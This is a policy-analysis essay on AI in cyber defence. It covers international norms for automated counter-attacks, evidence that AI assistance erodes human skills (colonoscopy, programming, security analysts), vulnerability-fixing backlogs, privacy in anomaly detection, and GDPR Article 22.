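Taddeo and Floridi wrote their 2018 article after a group of UN experts had failed to agree on whether existing international law on self-defence, humanitarian protection and state responsibility applied in cyberspace. The US wanted to build on that law, while Cuba, Russia and China objected that this would "militarize" cyberspace. In the article, they ask NATO and the EU to take three steps while the UN process is stuck.

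States should agree on legitimate targets and proportionate responses. They should require allies to test their defensive AI against each other's before deploying it, and to share the serious vulnerabilities they find. They should also monitor compliance, with a body such as the UN Security Council ruling on violations and states imposing sanctions.

The tests among allies are the most practical of these proposals, but escalation depends on how a system interacts with an opponent's system, and no ally can supply a copy of that. Enforcement is the weakest part. The US, Russia and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council could hardly punish the states with the strongest cyber forces. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that states could lose control of fully autonomous cyber-weapons. Alongside political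 measures and defensive AI, it recommends analogue resilience, which needs no agreement with rivals. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a day is less vulnerable to mistakes made by any side.

The 2021 paper sets out five principles for a defence ministry's own use of AI: uses should be justified and possible to override; systems and processes should be just and transparent; humans should keep moral responsibility; humans should have meaningful control; and the systems should be reliable. The principle of control rules out "fire and forget" uses. At a minimum, somebody who understands the system must be able to unplug it in time. An automated exchange that lasts seconds can't meet this condition, so the principle seems to forbid fully automatic counter-attacks, although the paper doesn't say so directly.

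Taddeo's book combines such principles with just war theory, the tradition behind the laws of war. The book does not oppose military AI. In the interview, Taddeo called it reckless for democracies to give up AI in defence. But she also asked whether they had enough trained people to notice a system's mistakes, and whether those people would have the time and freedom to intervene.

Some governments have adopted their own principles. In *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), the UK government promises to define roles and responsibilities and to comply with international law. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose that an independent ethics board turn such general promises into criteria for particular systems.

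States at the UN have moved past the deadlock of 2017. In 2021 a new group of experts agreed that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations during armed conflict, and in July 2025 a working group open to all members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security. But the UN's peacetime norms are voluntary, and none of these agreements sets a specific limit on automated counter-attacks. The 2015 norm protecting critical infrastructure covers activity that "intentionally damages" it, so a government whose AI had wiped the hospital's server could reply that nobody intended the damage.

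## Delegated threat detection: lost skills and surveillance

People need to be able to find intruders themselves when a threat detector fails. CEPS therefore wants experts to keep finding vulnerabilities and detecting threats, as radiologists keep reading X-rays and pilots keep landing aircraft. It also notes that the US Navy has resumed teaching sailors to navigate by the stars, amid fears of cyber-attacks on electronic navigation.

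Analysts can lose the skill of spotting stolen passwords in login records once AI takes over that job, and recruits who join later may never acquire it. Some skills fade harmlessly because nobody needs them any more, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. For example, navigating by the stars probably looked obsolete until the Navy began to worry about its electronics.

### Losing a skill: evidence from colonoscopy

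The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

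This was an observational study of existing records, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every other difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

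With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the earlier unassisted rate of 28.4%. A simple loss of skill doesn't explain this well, because the AI should have made up for it if doctors had only become worse at working alone. The difference may be chance, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to forget decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, and the skill might return after the AI was removed.

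A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested roughly this by following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trainees' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The results don't rule out a modest loss of skill, because the uncertainty for the experienced doctors allows for a drop to about 23%.

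Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss could be a problem for a security team, because the analysts who take over when a detector fails will have been relying on it until then, much like the doctors in Poland.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Attackers, unlike polyps, keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so analysts have to relearn part of their job whether or not they use AI. But a security AI may close most alerts before any person sees them, while an endoscopist with AI still examines every patient, so analysts could get much less practice than the doctors did.

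### Never acquiring a skill: evidence from programming

The closest evidence on recruits comes from programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

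Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, while those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. These averages are tentative because Shen and Tamkin divided the AI group into six patterns of use. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

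*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar split between performance and learning. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for students without it, but the students without AI did better on both later tests of what they remembered. Immediately after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group.

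Other experiments suggest that using AI need not erode skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. Fan also describes a trial with about a thousand school pupils learning mathematics. A chatbot that gave answers lowered their later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable harm. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

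Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The experiments do suggest, however, that a recruit in training should judge an alert before the AI comments on it.

### What is known about security analysts

No study seems to measure whether analysts get worse at detecting threats after working with AI. Research on these analysts consists mostly of interviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. In almost every interview, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks. One analyst expected a generation that would rely completely on AI, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. A manager described how colleagues who find the tool reliable skip one review,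 then another, until the AI is making decisions without anyone noticing.

These are expectations, and experts have an interest in believing that their expertise is irreplaceable. But a few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check the AI's output themselves, which is stronger evidence than a forecast. An experiment in which junior and senior analysts assess alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, would help most, but Thurner and colleagues leave it to future work.

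*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the strongest version of the argument about recruits. If AI does the junior work, newcomers may learn to operate powerful tools without the knowledge to correct them, and then they can't usefully intervene when an attacker manipulates the AI. The argument is plausible but is not backed by measurements.

A security team could collect the missing evidence itself while keeping its analysts in practice. Suppose it receives 1,000 alerts a day and has analysts judge 50 of them without seeing the AI's verdict. At five minutes each, this would take about four hours a day. But if only one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, the analysts would see one every 200 days on average, which is too rarely to keep them in practice. The team would have to mix in simulated attacks, and it could then track the share that analysts caught to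 see whether their skills were declining.

### The gains from delegation

Delegating threat detection to AI may erode analysts' skills, but it also has a large benefit. In the 2020 talk, published by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, Taddeo said that AI monitoring can cut the time an intruder goes unnoticed from days to hours or even minutes. Analysts also face more alerts than they can properly examine, many of them false, and tired analysts miss attacks too.

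The medical figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors find 8.1 points more with AI and 6 points fewer when it is off, AI improves detection overall as long as it is on more than about 43% of the time. A security AI should easily be on that often. But this calculation assumes that failures are random, whereas an attacker who can disable the detector will strike when it is off.

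Delegation has gone furthest in finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

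This backlog may reflect a shortage of time, so it doesn't prove that human experts are still indispensable. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, decide which ones are urgent, and make sure that a patch doesn't break something else. Maintainers may know exactly how to do this but lack the hours, since many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers. Some flaws may also have been too recent to fix, or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger.

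More automation could help show whether the backlog comes from a shortage of labour or of expertise. AI can already write patches, as DARPA's second contest showed. If maintainers could clear the backlog simply by accepting such patches, they lacked labour, but if the patches piled up waiting for a competent reviewer, they lacked expertise. Either way, the backlog gives little support to the idea that experts must keep *finding* flaws by hand, since finding them is no longer what delays repairs. The best reason to keep teaching this skill is that people who have never found a flaw may be poor judges of whether a patch removes one.

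### What anomaly detection has to record

The privacy problem Taddeo raised in the 2020 talk arises because a detector needs a record of normal behaviour. Much network activity is people doing their jobs, so a typical record might include when and where employees log in, which devices they use, which files they open and how much data they send. Products like BehavioSec's can also use a person's typing rhythm or mouse movements.

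Collecting less data would protect privacy, but it can make detection worse. Suppose a company records only the time of each login, without names, and treats every login at night as suspicious. If 50 people work nights, it gets 50 false alarms every night. If the company keeps a record of each employee's logins, its software can ignore the night workers and raise an alarm when an accountant who never works late logs in at 3 a.m. Catching a thief who has stolen a night worker's password would require more intimate data, such as which files that worker usually opens or how they type.

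One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble theft and the model had no information about the company's routines.

A company can reduce the intrusion by replacing names with codes and letting analysts see a name only after an alert. It can also delete old records, though a detector with only two weeks of data may flag the monthly payroll run as an attack.

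The record needs protection too, since an intruder could learn a great deal about the staff from it. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who handle material as sensitive as patient records and financial transactions. All but one distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud versions at work. One security chief said that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

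### What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts

CEPS gives profiling as an example of the decisions that Article 22 covers, which is misleading because profiling is a way of analysing people and not in itself a decision about them. The article, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

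So Article 22 doesn't stop an employer from recording how its staff behave. It probably doesn't stop software from locking an account until the user confirms a password either, since the effect is minor. But it may apply if an employer suspends someone without pay because a program flagged their behaviour as suspicious, since that effect is much more serious.

Other parts of the GDPR govern the recording itself. Employers need a legal basis for it and may collect only what their purpose requires. Under Recital 49, network security counts as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. The rules are stricter when a company uses typing rhythms to identify people, because they then count as biometric data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies.

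A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved in the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. An employer whose analysts approve every suspension the software proposes could therefore still be breaking the rule. The analysts have to be able to weigh the evidence and overrule the software, which requires the skills that CEPS fears they will lose.
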